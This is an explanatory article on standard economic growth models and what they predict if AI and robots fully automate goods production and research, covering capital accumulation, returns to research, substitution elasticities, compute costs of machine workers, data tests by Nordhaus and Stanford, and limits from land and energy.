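# Explosive growth from full automation: what standard growth models predict

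## The growth model and what automation changes in it

Economic growth is the rise over time in the goods and services an economy produces. Income per person in the United States has grown by around 2% a year for about 150 years, and world output now grows by about 3% a year. Economists study this growth with growth models, which are short systems of equations in which a few inputs (machines, workers, knowledge, land) produce output, and part of that output goes toward increasing the inputs. They designed most of these models to explain steady growth, but the equations also have solutions for an economy in which machines do all the work, and those solutions look very different from steady growth.

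Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, worked through standard growth models for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated about an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100, defining it as AI that makes world output grow by 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the current pace. If economics gave good grounds for expecting 3% growth for the rest of the century, that would be reason to reject her forecast. Davidson therefore asked how plausible "explosive growth" is, meaning growth in world output of more than 30% a year. Output doubles in under three years at 30% growth, compared with 23 years at 3%. He found no strong reason in economic theory to rule out explosive growth.

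### Output, capital and saving

Write Y for output. The model is

Y = A · F(K, L)^a · W^(1−a)

K is capital (machinery, buildings, computers), L is labour, and F is a rule for combining the two. W is inputs in fixed supply, such as land. A is the technology level, meaning the stock of ideas, measured by how much output a given set of inputs yields. The exponent a is the combined share of capital and labour in production, and 1 − a is the share of the fixed inputs. The notation comes from a survey of the literature, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023). The survey puts the share of natural resources below 5%, so a is about 0.95.

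*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) gives the standard argument for why the exponents should add up to one. A firm can double a factory's output by building an identical factory on identical land, with identical machines and workers. It doesn't have to invent the product again, because any number of factories can use the same design at once. So doubling K, L and W doubles output if A stays the same. Doubling A as well quadruples output. Economists call this increasing returns, and every result about runaway growth starts from it.

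Capital grows when people save. If they invest a fraction s of output, and a fraction δ of the capital stock wears out each year, then

change in K per year = s·Y − δ·K

More machines produce more output, which can be invested in still more machines, but growth from this loop fades quickly if workers and technology stay fixed. Capital earns about 40% of output in recent data (call this share κ), which in the simplest version of the model means that doubling K alone multiplies output by 2^0.4, or 1.32. Suppose the capital stock is worth three years of output, people invest 24% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. Investment is then 8% of capital, so capital grows by 8% − 5% = 3% a year. If capital doubles while workers and technology stay fixed, investment is only 5.3% of the larger stock, 5% still wears out, and capital growth drops to 0.3% a year. Davidson illustrates this with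 a world flooded with good laptops, where the early ones make people more productive and the later ones sit in their boxes because nobody is left to use them.

### Where ideas come from

Saving cannot sustain growth without better technology, so the model needs a second equation, for the growth rate of A:

g_A is proportional to R^λ · A^(−β)

R is research input. Simple versions of the model set R equal to the number of researchers. In the full version, R is F(K, L)^b · W^(1−b), similar to the formula for goods production, because laboratories need equipment and energy as well as people. Here b is the combined share of capital and labour.

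The exponent λ measures crowding among researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers working at one time doubles the rate of discovery. If λ is 0.75, the rate rises only 1.68 times, because some researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β measures how steeply ideas get harder to find. With β = 3, doubling the technology level cuts the growth that a given research effort can produce to one eighth. Researchers take the easy discoveries first, which raises β, but earlier discoveries such as the internet help with later ones, which lowers it. Davidson sees no reason for these two effects to cancel exactly.

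What growth rate can last under this equation? For g_A to stay constant, R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. That means λ times the growth rate of research input must equal β times g_A, or

g_A = (λ/β) × growth rate of research input

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. The economy also converges to this rate from above or below. When technology grows faster than this rate, A^β outgrows R^λ and progress slows; when technology grows more slowly, progress speeds up.

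Economists have estimated r = 1/3 for the US economy, though estimates differ a good deal between industries and methods. With that value, if the number of researchers grows with the population at 1% a year, technology improves by 0.33% a year. The number of researchers doubles every 70 years, and each doubling of technology takes eight times as many researchers, so technology doubles about every 210 years. Income per person grows somewhat faster than technology because people invest part of the extra output in machines. If capital keeps its 40% share and land is left out, income per person grows by 0.33% divided by 0.6, or about 0.56% a year.

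That rate is steady but far below 2%. Jones explains the gap by arguing that the United States has grown faster than its long-run rate for decades. Population growth accounts for only about 20% of US growth since 1950. The rest came from better education, a better match of people to jobs and a rising share of people in research, none of which can rise forever. The model thus explains the steady growth of the past century partly by a series of one-off changes that happened to sustain it, which makes the explanation slightly suspect. It also predicts that growth will slow once those changes run out. Davidson still puts about 75% probability on this family of models as the explanation of recent growth.

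This family of models is called semi-endogenous growth theory and goes back to Jones (1995), *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Earlier theories, which in effect set β to zero, predicted that a larger research force would lead to permanently faster growth, but data from industrial countries did not fit that prediction. In Jones's model, growth still comes from research within the model, but its long-run rate depends on factors the model takes as given, above all population growth.

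### Why people matter so much

An input is accumulable, in Davidson's usage, if higher output makes it grow faster. Capital is accumulable, and labour once was too. When food was scarce, higher output allowed more children to survive, and the larger population produced more ideas, which raised output further. Annual growth in world output first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so the second tenfold rise took far less time than the first.

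From about 1880, families in the richer countries had fewer children as their incomes rose, a change known as the demographic transition. This broke the loop, because more output now raised incomes instead of population. Growth at the technological frontier stopped accelerating at about the same time, as the model predicts.

The evidence for this history is mixed. Michael Kremer's 1993 comparison of five regions long isolated from one another supports it. Their technology levels in 1500 ranked in exactly the order of their populations in 10,000 BCE. But many economic historians see a single jump around the Industrial Revolution rather than a smooth acceleration, and Davidson grants that the ancient figures are too uncertain to settle the question. The argument about automation does not depend on which view is right, because it needs only the equations and a workforce that investment can enlarge,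 which machines that do people's jobs would provide.

### What it takes for machines to replace people

Whether machines can stand in for people depends on F, and in particular on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines, firms raise the number of machines per worker by σ per cent. A standard formula, with equal weights on the two inputs, is

F(K, L) = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

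At σ = 1, F becomes √(KL). With labour held at one unit, adding machines gives the following values of F.

| Capital (K), with L = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 1,000 | 250,500 |

When σ is 0.5, F has a ceiling. A million machines produce barely more than a thousand do, because each machine needs some human attention and the supply of it is limited. When σ is 2, F has no ceiling and approaches one quarter of K, so doubling the machines eventually almost doubles F. Saving then no longer runs into the diminishing returns that made its effect on growth fade. With no workers at all, F is still one quarter of K, whereas in the other two columns it is zero.

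This is why σ = 1 is the dividing line. Davidson notes that when σ is above 1, some quantity of capital can completely replace any worker, though the quantity may be very large. The long-run results do not require the stronger condition of perfect substitution (infinite σ), in which a fixed number of machines always equals one worker. In the long run, F(K, L) can be replaced by L if σ is below 1, because labour is the bottleneck, and by K if σ is above 1. Fully automating a sector therefore replaces a quantity that investment cannot increase with one that it can.

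Trammell and Korinek share the consensus view that σ is at most 1 today, citing evidence that includes a 2022 review of estimates. Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman have argued that it is already above 1, in which case growth should be speeding up and labour's share of income shrinking towards zero. As Davidson says, a single σ for a whole economy is crude, because machines replace people far more easily in some tasks than in others.

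### Kinds of fast growth

Growth is "explosive" when world output grows by more than 30% a year. The other terms describe how the growth rate changes. Growth is exponential when the rate stays constant and super-exponential when it keeps rising. Two kinds of super-exponential growth recur in the models. In double-exponential growth, the rate itself rises exponentially, and output stays finite at every date. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises so fast that output in the model reaches infinity at a finite date. The table gives made-up examples that all start at 3% a year.

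| Year | Exponential | Super-exponential: rate rises 0.1 points a year | Double-exponential: rate doubles every 25 years | Hyperbolic: infinite output in year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 50 | 3% | 8% | 12% | 6% |
| 75 | 3% | 10.5% | 24% | 12% |
| 90 | 3% | 12% | 36% | 30% |
| 99 | 3% | 12.9% | 47% | 300% |

The growth rate in the second column rises forever but is still not explosive after a century. The double-exponential path passes 30% in year 83, seven years before the hyperbolic one, so the type of growth alone does not determine when growth passes 30%. An economy could also grow explosively at a constant 35%, without any acceleration. Usage varies between authors, and Trammell and Korinek sometimes call hyperbolic growth "explosive".

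Some critics reject any model that predicts infinite output, because infinite output is impossible. Davidson replies that every model applies only within some range, and that this one would fail at physical limits, long before output became infinite, but might be informative up to that point. Some models of explosive growth never predict infinite output.

### Davidson's four cases

The model has two sectors, one making goods and one discovering ideas, each with its own σ. That gives four cases: machines can replace people in neither sector, in goods production only, in idea discovery only, or in both. To be conservative, Davidson keeps the fixed input in both equations. He also sets λ to 1. With reasonable parameter values, automating both sectors produces super-exponential growth, but automating only one may not.

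With neither sector automated, labour is the bottleneck in both, so the rule from the last table replaces F with L twice. Davidson's proof holds the labour force fixed. Only technology (A) can then keep growing, and it gets harder to improve as it advances. If technology improves by 1% a year at the start and β is 3, it takes 233 years to double, and by then the rate of improvement has fallen to an eighth of 1%. Growth keeps slowing but never stops. A growing population sustains growth, but only at a steady rate of r times population growth. The United Nations expects population growth to slow over this century, so Davidson's default forecast without major progress in AI is that economic growth will slow too.

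Without automation or population growth, growth accelerates only if β is negative, because each improvement in technology then makes the next percentage gain easier for the same number of researchers. If the number of researchers is rising, β = 0 is enough, because research effort grows while each percentage gain gets no harder. The evidence strongly suggests that β is positive. Since the 1930s, US productivity growth has been flat or falling while research effort has multiplied, and Jones estimates that β is about 3 for the US economy if λ is 1.

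One loose end is the borderline, σ = 1, where capital does part of the work in both sectors without being able to take over. Capital still feeds a loop there: better technology raises output, which pays for more equipment, including laboratory equipment. In the long run capital keeps pace with output, which makes K proportional to A^(1/(1−κ)). If capital's share in research is also κ, the research equation becomes

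g_A is proportional to A^(κ/(1−κ) − β)

Growth accelerates only if the exponent is positive. If κ is 0.4, β must be below 0.67, which is less than a quarter of Jones's figure.

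## Automating goods production alone

Suppose machines can do every job in making goods and services, while people still do all the research. Leave fixed inputs such as land out of the formula for now, although they would eventually hold growth to a steady rate. In the long run K then takes the place of F(K, L), and output becomes

Y = A · K

A now means yearly output per unit of capital or, as Trammell and Korinek put it, the number of machines one machine can build in a year. People who keep working still add to output, but their share of income falls towards zero as the machines multiply.

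Putting this into the equation for capital and dividing by K gives capital's growth rate:

g_K = s·A − δ

K no longer appears on the right-hand side, so growth no longer slows as capital accumulates. When capital doubles, output also doubles, and the growth rate stays constant.

### Three paths for technology

If A is constant, the economy grows exponentially at a rate of s·A − δ, even without new ideas or more people. With a saving rate (s) of 25%, depreciation (δ) of 5% and today's ratio of output to capital (A) of about one third, growth is 3.3% a year forever, roughly the world's current rate.

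If A grows at a constant rate, s·A grows exponentially too. Growth is then double-exponential, because each year there are more machines and they are better at making machines.

However, under the research equation, g_A can stay constant only if research input keeps rising. With a fixed number of researchers, g_A is proportional to A^(−β), so A^β rises by the same amount every year. A therefore rises as time to the power 1/β (the cube root of time if β is 3), and the economy's growth rate rises slowly in the same way. The table compares the three paths. In the two where A rises, it improves by 1% in the first year.

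| Years after automation | A constant | Researchers constant, β = 3 | A rises 1% every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 50 | 3.3% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 3.3% | 8.2% | 17.7% |
| 150 | 3.3% | 9.7% | 32.3% |

These are growth rates of capital. Output grows faster by g_A, which is at most one percentage point here.

### What 30% growth requires

Two of these paths accelerate forever, but only one becomes explosive within 150 years. Setting s·A − δ equal to 30% gives

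A = (0.30 + δ) / s

With s = 25% and δ = 5%, A has to be 1.4. The economy would have to produce, every year, output worth 1.4 times its entire capital stock, so the average machine would produce its own value in under nine months. Starting from one third, A gets there in about 144 years if it rises 1% a year and in 29 years if it rises 5%. (Output growth passes 30% a little earlier, after 141 and 26 years, because better technology also raises output directly.)

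The other parameters change these dates considerably. A saving rate of 40% lowers the threshold to 0.88 and shortens the waits to 97 and 19 years. If capital wears out at 30% a year, as computers might, the threshold is 2.4 and the waits are 197 and 39 years.

The rate could be even lower than 1% a year. At 0.33% a year, the long-run rate when the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, the wait is about 430 years. With a constant number of researchers, it is about 2,400 years. Workers who lose their jobs in production could move into research, and ten times as many researchers would cut the 2,400-year wait to about 240 years if there were no crowding.

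Trammell and Korinek are more optimistic about speed. They expect automated production to raise growth dramatically unless saving is negligible or A is very low, partly because they expect research to change direction. Since the Industrial Revolution, rich countries have mainly made labour more productive, by about 2% a year, because labour was the bottleneck. Once machines do all the work, improving machines becomes more profitable. If the same effort raised A by 2% a year, the wait would be 72 years.

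### How cheap a machine worker has to be

All these waits are based on A = 1/3, the ratio for an economy whose machines need workers. A machine that replaces a worker outright might produce far more relative to its cost, in which case A would jump when automation arrived. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculated how cheap such a machine would have to be to cause explosive growth without any technological progress.

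In their model, output depends on workers and ordinary capital with exponents of 0.7 and 0.3. Investment can buy more equipment, or it can buy AI systems that each do one person's work and cost c dollars. Both stocks then grow together, and if depreciation is small the growth rate is proportional to s / c^0.7. Using a US capital stock of $70 trillion and a labour force of 165 million, Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth exceeds 30% if

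c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

At a saving rate of 20%, a machine worker may cost up to $15,000. At 40% it may cost about $40,000.

To work out the actual cost, they start from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, that much computing would cost around $15,000 at 2023 prices. A saving rate of 20%, which is ordinary by Western standards and low by East Asian ones, would then be enough. In the Y = AK model, machine workers at this price would raise A from one third to about 1.5 without any further improvement in technology.

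The $15,000 looks too low, though, because it is closer to the cost of one year's work, whereas the relevant cost in the model is that of adding a worker to the stock. Erdil and Besiroglu assume a $30,000 chip that runs for three years at 40% utilisation, with a $30,000 energy bill. The chip supplies enough computing for 1.6 workers, so each worker costs $37,500 over its life, which raises the required saving rate to 38%. A three-year life also implies depreciation of around 30% a year, which by their own reckoning doubles the required rate to about 76%, more than any economy saves. But they also estimate that hardware prices halve roughly every 2.5 years, and about six years of such declines would bring the requirement down to 25%. The correction therefore delays their result by some years but doesn't change the mechanism.

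The estimate of the brain's computing power matters more. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, Erdil and Besiroglu's original arithmetic puts the cost of a machine worker at $150,000 and the required saving rate at 100%. They accept that explosive growth looks unlikely in that case at 2023 prices. They also leave out the cost of robot bodies (an industrial spot-welding robot costs around $100,000) and the effect of surging demand on chip prices. Other factors could lower the cost, since software might become more efficient than the brain and one training run can serve any number of copies.

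Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could run at most 100 million machine workers, fewer than the US labour force. Trammell and Korinek, using the same figure for the brain's computing power, estimate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could support about 10 million. That stock had doubled about every ten months for six years. If it kept doing so, it could support as many machine workers as there are people in the US labour force after about another 40 months. Erdil and Besiroglu find that investment delays of a few years lower the predicted growth rate only slightly.

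Output per person may be especially hard to raise in an economy that automates production but not research. Doubling the human population might well double output without making anyone richer. But AI workers' own consumption doesn't count as output, so growth in an economy full of them has to consist of more and better things for the same number of people, which may be hard without new inventions. Erdil and Besiroglu partly accept this objection and expect explosive growth to be significantly more difficult if AI cannot speed up research. They argue, however, that there is still a lot of room to grow with existing technology. If resources were plentiful, bringing everyone in a typical country up to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply output many times over.

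Trammell and Korinek point out that if machines able to do all work exist, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying, however expensive they are. Firms then start using them when the machines barely cover their cost, so A does not jump and growth picks up gradually.

### Whether people would stop saving

The growth rate is s·A − δ, so a fall in the saving rate s could cancel a rise in technology A. To hold growth steady, the saving rate would have to halve each time A doubled. Very rich people might well see less reason to save. Automation would also change who does the saving, and the effect on the saving rate is hard to predict. People who live off capital currently save more than people who live off wages, and automation shifts income towards capital owners. But some economists model a world in which retirees who spend freely hold most of the capital.

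Higher A also raises the reward for saving, because a unit of capital now earns A − δ a year. The standard theory of saving weighs that reward against the reasons to spend now:

growth rate of consumption = (A − δ − i) / η

Here i is the yearly rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If A grows at a constant rate and η is constant, the right-hand side eventually grows exponentially, and consumption can keep accelerating only if output does too. Trammell and Korinek conclude that saving cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration.

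Suppose impatience is 2%, depreciation is 5% and η is 4, which is a fairly strong preference for spending now when the future will be richer. If A stays at one third, people save 35% of income and the economy grows by 6.6% a year. At two thirds they save 30% and growth is 15%, and at 1.4 they save 27% and growth is 33%. As A keeps rising, the saving rate falls only toward a floor of 1/η, here 25%, so growth keeps accelerating. A higher η lowers that floor and slows growth at every level of A. The acceleration stops only if η rises without limit, and fast enough, as people get richer. People would have to become so satisfied that almost no return would persuade them to postpone consumption.

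### Machines that build machines

So far one formula has covered everything the economy makes. But the feedback from capital to more capital runs only through the industries that make capital goods: robots, chips, factories, power stations. If machines could do all the work there, the capital stock could grow at s·A − δ even though restaurants and nursing homes still needed people. (In this version, s is the share of capital that goes into building more capital.)

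How much consumers gain depends on σ in the industries that serve them. If it is above 1, those industries can dispense with workers too, and the economy is back at Y = AK. If it is below 1, labour limits consumption however many machines there are. At exactly 1, consumption is

C = ((1 − s)·K)^κ · L^(1−κ)

and with a constant workforce it grows at κ times the growth rate of capital. If κ is 0.4, a capital stock growing by 30% a year raises consumption by only 12% a year. Measured output would grow somewhat faster than that, since it includes the new machines. For consumption to grow by 30%, capital would have to grow by 75% a year, which requires A = 3.2 in the machine-building industries rather than 1.4.

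In this borderline case, workers keep a constant share of the income from consumer goods, so very fast growth need not push labour's share to zero. Trammell and Korinek see this case as a possible extreme of the familiar trend in which manufacturing relies increasingly on machines while services continue to employ people. They put little weight on it because it requires σ to be exactly 1.

Mookherjee and Ray (2022), in *Growth, Automation and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, set out conditions under which growth continues and labour's share does decline. The central condition is self-replication, meaning that robots and other capital can produce robot services without people. This keeps robots from becoming expensive as the economy grows, while human labour, which cannot be manufactured, becomes more expensive relative to them. Automation must also be technically possible in every sector, at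 least some households must be patient enough to keep investing, and people must not shift their spending further and further towards things that only humans make as they get richer. The last condition is the most doubtful, since richer people may well want more human care and live performance.

### Looking for signs in the data

If an economy is heading for this kind of growth, national statistics should show signs of it. William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, devised tests for these signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He uses "singularity" to mean growth above 20% a year, rather than infinite output.

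In his model, the labour force is constant, σ between labour and information capital (computers, software and the like) is 1.25, and technology makes capital 10% more productive each year. Because σ is above 1, capital's share of income rises towards 100% and the economy comes to resemble Y = AK with A growing at a constant rate. In his simulation, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. With Y = AK from the start, a 10% annual rise in A would bring 30% growth in 14 years. The simulation takes longer because σ is only slightly above 1, so workers remain important for decades. Their wages rise rapidly even as their share of income falls towards zero, because each worker has ever more capital to work with.

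Nordhaus then checked whether US data looked like the early part of such a path. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates several of his tests monthly, and the table includes its July 2026 ratings.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's finding | Stanford rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour above 1 | No clear sign | Not tracked: hard to measure |
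| Productivity growth rising | Slowing | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rising | Rising, but about a century from the level required | Strong evidence |
| Capital rising relative to output | Slowly falling | Not tracked: direction unclear |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Rising, but more than a century away | Mild to strong, depending on the measure |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Trammell and Korinek reported in 2025 that one of them had extended Nordhaus's analysis to that year, in unpublished work, and that the conclusions had not changed. In July 2026, Stanford's researchers likewise saw no decisive evidence of a transformation. They rated six of their 12 indicators neutral, four mild and two strong.

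The strong ratings are less dramatic than they sound because the method compares each series with its trend value in 2010. A series can therefore score highly by continuing a long-running rise, as capital's share of income has done.

The test based on the ratio of capital to output may even have the direction of change wrong. In Y = AK this ratio is 1/A, so it would fall from 3 to about 0.7 as growth rose to 30%. Nordhaus counted better machines as more capital, which raises the ratio. Stanford's researchers dropped the test because some kinds of capital might accumulate early in the transition, while later each unit would produce more and more.

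A larger limitation is that σ is fixed in Nordhaus's model, so the economy takes decades to approach explosive growth, and signs of it appear in the data long beforehand. If σ is below 1 today and AI raises it above 1 within a few years, most of the warning signs would appear only once the change was under way. His tests are therefore good evidence that the economy was not already on the slow path he modelled, but much weaker evidence about when machines will become able to replace workers.

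Stanford's researchers have a more direct measure of progress towards self-replicating machines. They trace each dollar spent on a product through its whole supply chain and calculate the share that ends up as payment for capital rather than labour. A share of 100% would mean that machines were making the product, and everything that goes into it, without people. In July 2026, the share for electronics was flat or slightly falling, and the highest share for any industry was below its peak from earlier this century. Trammell and Korinek also found little sign of self-replication in the supply chains for robots and computer equipment.

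## Land, energy and other inputs that cannot be multiplied

Machines that build machines still need sites, energy and minerals, which the formula Y = A · K leaves out. With the fixed input W put back, automating all goods production gives

Y = A · K^a · W^(1−a)

Dividing the capital equation by K, as before, gives

g_K = s·A·(W/K)^(1−a) − δ

K appears again on the right-hand side. As machines multiply, more of them share the same land, so each produces less. The effect is weak when the fixed input's share is small. With a share of 5%, doubling the capital stock lowers output per machine by only 3.4%. With the 25% saving rate and 5% depreciation used earlier, an economy that initially grew at 3.3% a year would accumulate about 27,000 times its original capital before growth stopped, even without technological progress.

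If technology improves at a constant rate, growth settles at a constant rate too. People invest a constant fraction of output, so in the long run capital grows as fast as output does. Output growth is g_A plus a times capital growth, and W adds nothing because it never grows. So

g_Y = g_A + a·g_Y, which gives g_Y = g_A / (1 − a)

The same formula applies to today's economy if the workforce is constant, because labour is then an input that investment cannot increase. Capital's share replaces *a* in the formula. Trammell and Korinek, who derive the formula, put that share at one third.

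| Share of inputs that investment cannot enlarge | Long-run growth | g_A needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 67% (today) | 1.5 × g_A | 20% a year |
| 10% | 10 × g_A | 3% a year |
| 5% | 20 × g_A | 1.5% a year |

Automation therefore raises the long-run growth rate once, to a new constant level, rather than making it rise forever as it would without a fixed input. Trammell and Korinek call this difference a technicality when the fixed share is close to zero, because the new growth rate is then very high. The saving rate affects how much capital the economy accumulates, but not its long-run growth rate.

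But the economy may take a long time to reach the new rate. The next table repeats the earlier example, in which A starts at one third and rises by 1% a year, and shows the growth rate of capital.

| Years after automation | No fixed input | 5% share | 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 50 | 8.7% | 7.1% | 5.9% |
| 100 | 17.7% | 10.9% | 7.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 14.1% | 8.8% |
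| Long run | No limit | 20% | 10% |

Cheap machine workers would alter growth along the way but not the rate it eventually approaches. If they raised A to 1.5 on arrival, output growth would start at about 32%, stay above 30% for roughly a decade and then fall gradually towards 20% (with a 5% share).

### Why the jump needs more and more researchers

The formula multiplies g_A, the growth rate of technology, so output growth depends on how quickly new ideas arrive. People still do the research in this case, and with r = 1/3, technology improves in the long run at a third of the rate at which the number of researchers grows. If that number grows by 1% a year, output grows by 6.7%, which is about twice today's rate but well below 30%. For output to grow by 30% a year, the number of researchers would have to grow by 4.5% a year indefinitely, or by 9% if the fixed share were 10%.

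If the number of researchers stops growing, g_A falls towards zero, and so does the growth rate it can support, which is twenty times g_A. Suppose technology is improving by 1.5% a year when the number of researchers levels off, and β is 3. After 22 years g_A has halved, so the growth rate it can support has fallen from 30% to 15%. After a century that rate is 5.5%, with output still rising, but ever more slowly.

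As before, displaced workers could postpone this by moving into research. A hundredfold increase in the world's researchers, from about 10 million to a billion, would allow growth of 4.5% a year for about a century, though later recruits would probably be less productive than earlier ones. If research were automated too, investment could increase research input without new recruits.

### Hanson's economy of computers

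Growth can be explosive even if fixed inputs have a much larger share, provided the machines that replace people keep getting cheaper. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), worked out what happens when computers take over all labour in such an economy. He gives labour an exponent of 0.25, ordinary capital (including education) 0.5 and computers 0.02. These add up to 0.77, and the 0.23 needed to reach 1 acts like a fixed input with a 23% share. Hanson chose diminishing returns to keep growth from accelerating without limit.

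General technology improves by 1% a year, and the human population grows by 1.5%. Computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of 34.7% a year. The model treats all three trends as given. It also assumes that capital never wears out and that new machines are ready for use at once.

If spending on computers keeps pace with output, the stock of computers grows at the rate of output growth plus the rate at which prices fall. Before computers can replace people, growth is

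(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.52) = 4.3% a year

Once they can, labour's exponent passes to computers, which now have 0.27:

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.77) = 45% a year

Output then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

Most of this increase comes from falling computer prices. If prices were constant, growth after the takeover would be 1% / 0.23, or 4.3%, which happens to equal the rate before it. If prices halved every 2.5 years, Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for recent hardware, growth would be 37%. Growth would be below 30% if halving took longer than about 3.2 years. Hanson doesn't say who would keep prices falling. If that depends on human researchers, growth could slow from his 45% for the same reason as before.

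The size of the fixed share also matters a great deal. Hanson raises all the exponents by a fifth, which cuts that share from 23% to about 8%, and slows general technology to keep growth before the takeover the same. The doubling time then falls below six months. Reserving some jobs for people slows growth. If labour keeps an exponent of 0.05 because customers want a human to serve them, output doubles every 27 months, which is still growth of about 31% a year.

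In one variant of Hanson's model, technology improves with production experience. Lowering labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 then cuts the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 steady growth is no longer possible. These results reflect the variant's parameters more than automation, because the parameters put the economy close to runaway growth before computers replace anyone. Hanson relies on the simpler model.

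### How large the fixed share is

Hanson's 23% is well above the share of world income that owners of natural resources earn. Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, added up the income from fossil fuels, minerals, timber, crop land and pasture. The total was less than 5% of world income, and recently about 3%. This share has shown no upward or downward trend since 1970, although the world's population doubled in that time.

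The estimate leaves out urban land on the grounds that people can make more of it and that its price mostly reflects the buildings and people nearby. This is reasonable for a question about population size, but an economy of robots might still compete for particular sites, such as those near ports or power, and counting these would raise the share. Raising the share from 5% to 10% doubles the technological progress needed for 30% growth, so even a modest omission matters.

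A bigger uncertainty is whether the share would stay small. The formula g_A / (1 − a) assumes that σ between the fixed input and everything else is exactly 1, which keeps the share constant however scarce the fixed input becomes. If they are gross complements (σ below 1), extra machines are of little use without extra land or energy. Firms then bid up the price of the fixed input so much that its owners take a growing share of income. The odds form of the share follows a simple rule:

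share / (1 − share) is proportional to (K/W)^((1−σ)/σ)

The table starts from a share of 5% and multiplies the machines while the fixed input stays the same.

| Increase in machines | Years this takes at 30% growth | Share if σ = 1 | Share if σ = 0.8 | Share if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9 | 5% | 9% | 34% |
| 100 times | 18 | 5% | 14% | 84% |
| 1,000 times | 26 | 5% | 23% | 98% |

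With σ at 0.5, a tenfold increase in machines cuts the multiplier on g_A from 20 to about 3. As the fixed inputs' share of income approaches 100%, the multiplier approaches 1 and output grows no faster than technology. Automation would then cause a long boom without permanently raising the growth rate.

### Whether resources are gross complements

Resources' share of income has been flat since 1970, which looks reassuring because capital and labour have grown much faster than the use of farmland, fresh water, timber or wild fish. If resources were strong complements to other inputs, their growing relative scarcity should have raised their share. Eden and Kuruc therefore infer that σ is close to 1. σ would have to be below about 0.25 for a halving of resource use per unit of other inputs to raise the share to 30%.

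That inference depends on technology improving all inputs equally. If inventors respond to scarcity by finding ways to use less of the scarce input, its share can stay flat even when σ is low. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, found evidence of this for fossil fuel in the United States. In the short run, σ between energy and the combination of capital and labour is very low, so firms can do little to replace energy when it becomes expensive. But energy-saving technology took off after the oil shocks of the 1970s, which made energy much easier to replace in the long run. The same economists' global model in *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2022) also combines low short-run substitutability with fairly stable long-run cost shares.

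Trammell and Korinek take this kind of evidence to suggest that the resource share has stayed low only because resource-saving technology kept improving. If so, long-run output after automation is roughly Z · W, where W is the fixed quantity of resources and Z is the output that technology can get from each unit. Output can then grow no faster than Z. If only goods production is automated, improvements in Z would have to come from human researchers.

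Faster growth makes the problem harder. Energy-saving technology had decades to adapt to an economy growing at around 3% a year. At 30%, the economy would grow tenfold in nine years, and the low short-run value of σ may apply over so short a period. A thousandfold increase in machines is also very far outside historical experience, where Eden and Kuruc warn against applying their own estimate.

### How much room there is

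None of this matters much while the supply of resources can still expand. W stands for inputs in fixed supply, but people use only a small part of the land and energy available. Trammell and Korinek note that the world consumes energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the room for expansion at about a thousandfold in one calculation and ten-thousandfold in another. Capturing all the sunlight would mean covering the planet, but capturing just 1% would allow a fiftyfold increase in energy use, enough for 15 years of 30% annual growth with no gain in efficiency.

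Land is a tighter constraint. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they could expand 67-fold if buildings replaced every farm and forest. Minerals look less restrictive, because the rare-earth metals used in electronics occur at low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, and an economy with enough energy could extract them.

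Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that land and energy still allow explosive growth if the transition to full automation takes 20 years or less. They also consider a cruder argument. World growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the early agricultural era, and in that time one new bottleneck appeared, the slow growth of the human population. From this, a statistical rule of thumb gives a 40% chance that another bottleneck will appear before growth speeds up another tenfold. A single past bottleneck is weak evidence for such an estimate, and they settle on a lower probability, judging it "unlikely" that fixed inputs would block explosive growth.

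Some critics argue instead that the laws of physics would prevent explosive growth, because the speed of light limits how fast an economy can spread and thermodynamics limits how much work or computation a given amount of energy can do. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that such limits will stop growth eventually, but think they are too far away to matter this century and consider it "very unlikely" that they would prevent explosive growth. They estimate that physics would allow 10^40 computer operations a year on Earth, enough to run 10^17 virtual workers, or about ten million times the present population. If each worker also needed as much energy as a person uses today, there would still be enough for a thousand to ten thousand times the present population. Davidson adds that some biological populations grow by more than 30% a year, so it is physically possible for complex systems to grow that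 fast. He gives a less than 50% chance that a bottleneck of any kind would prevent 30% growth.
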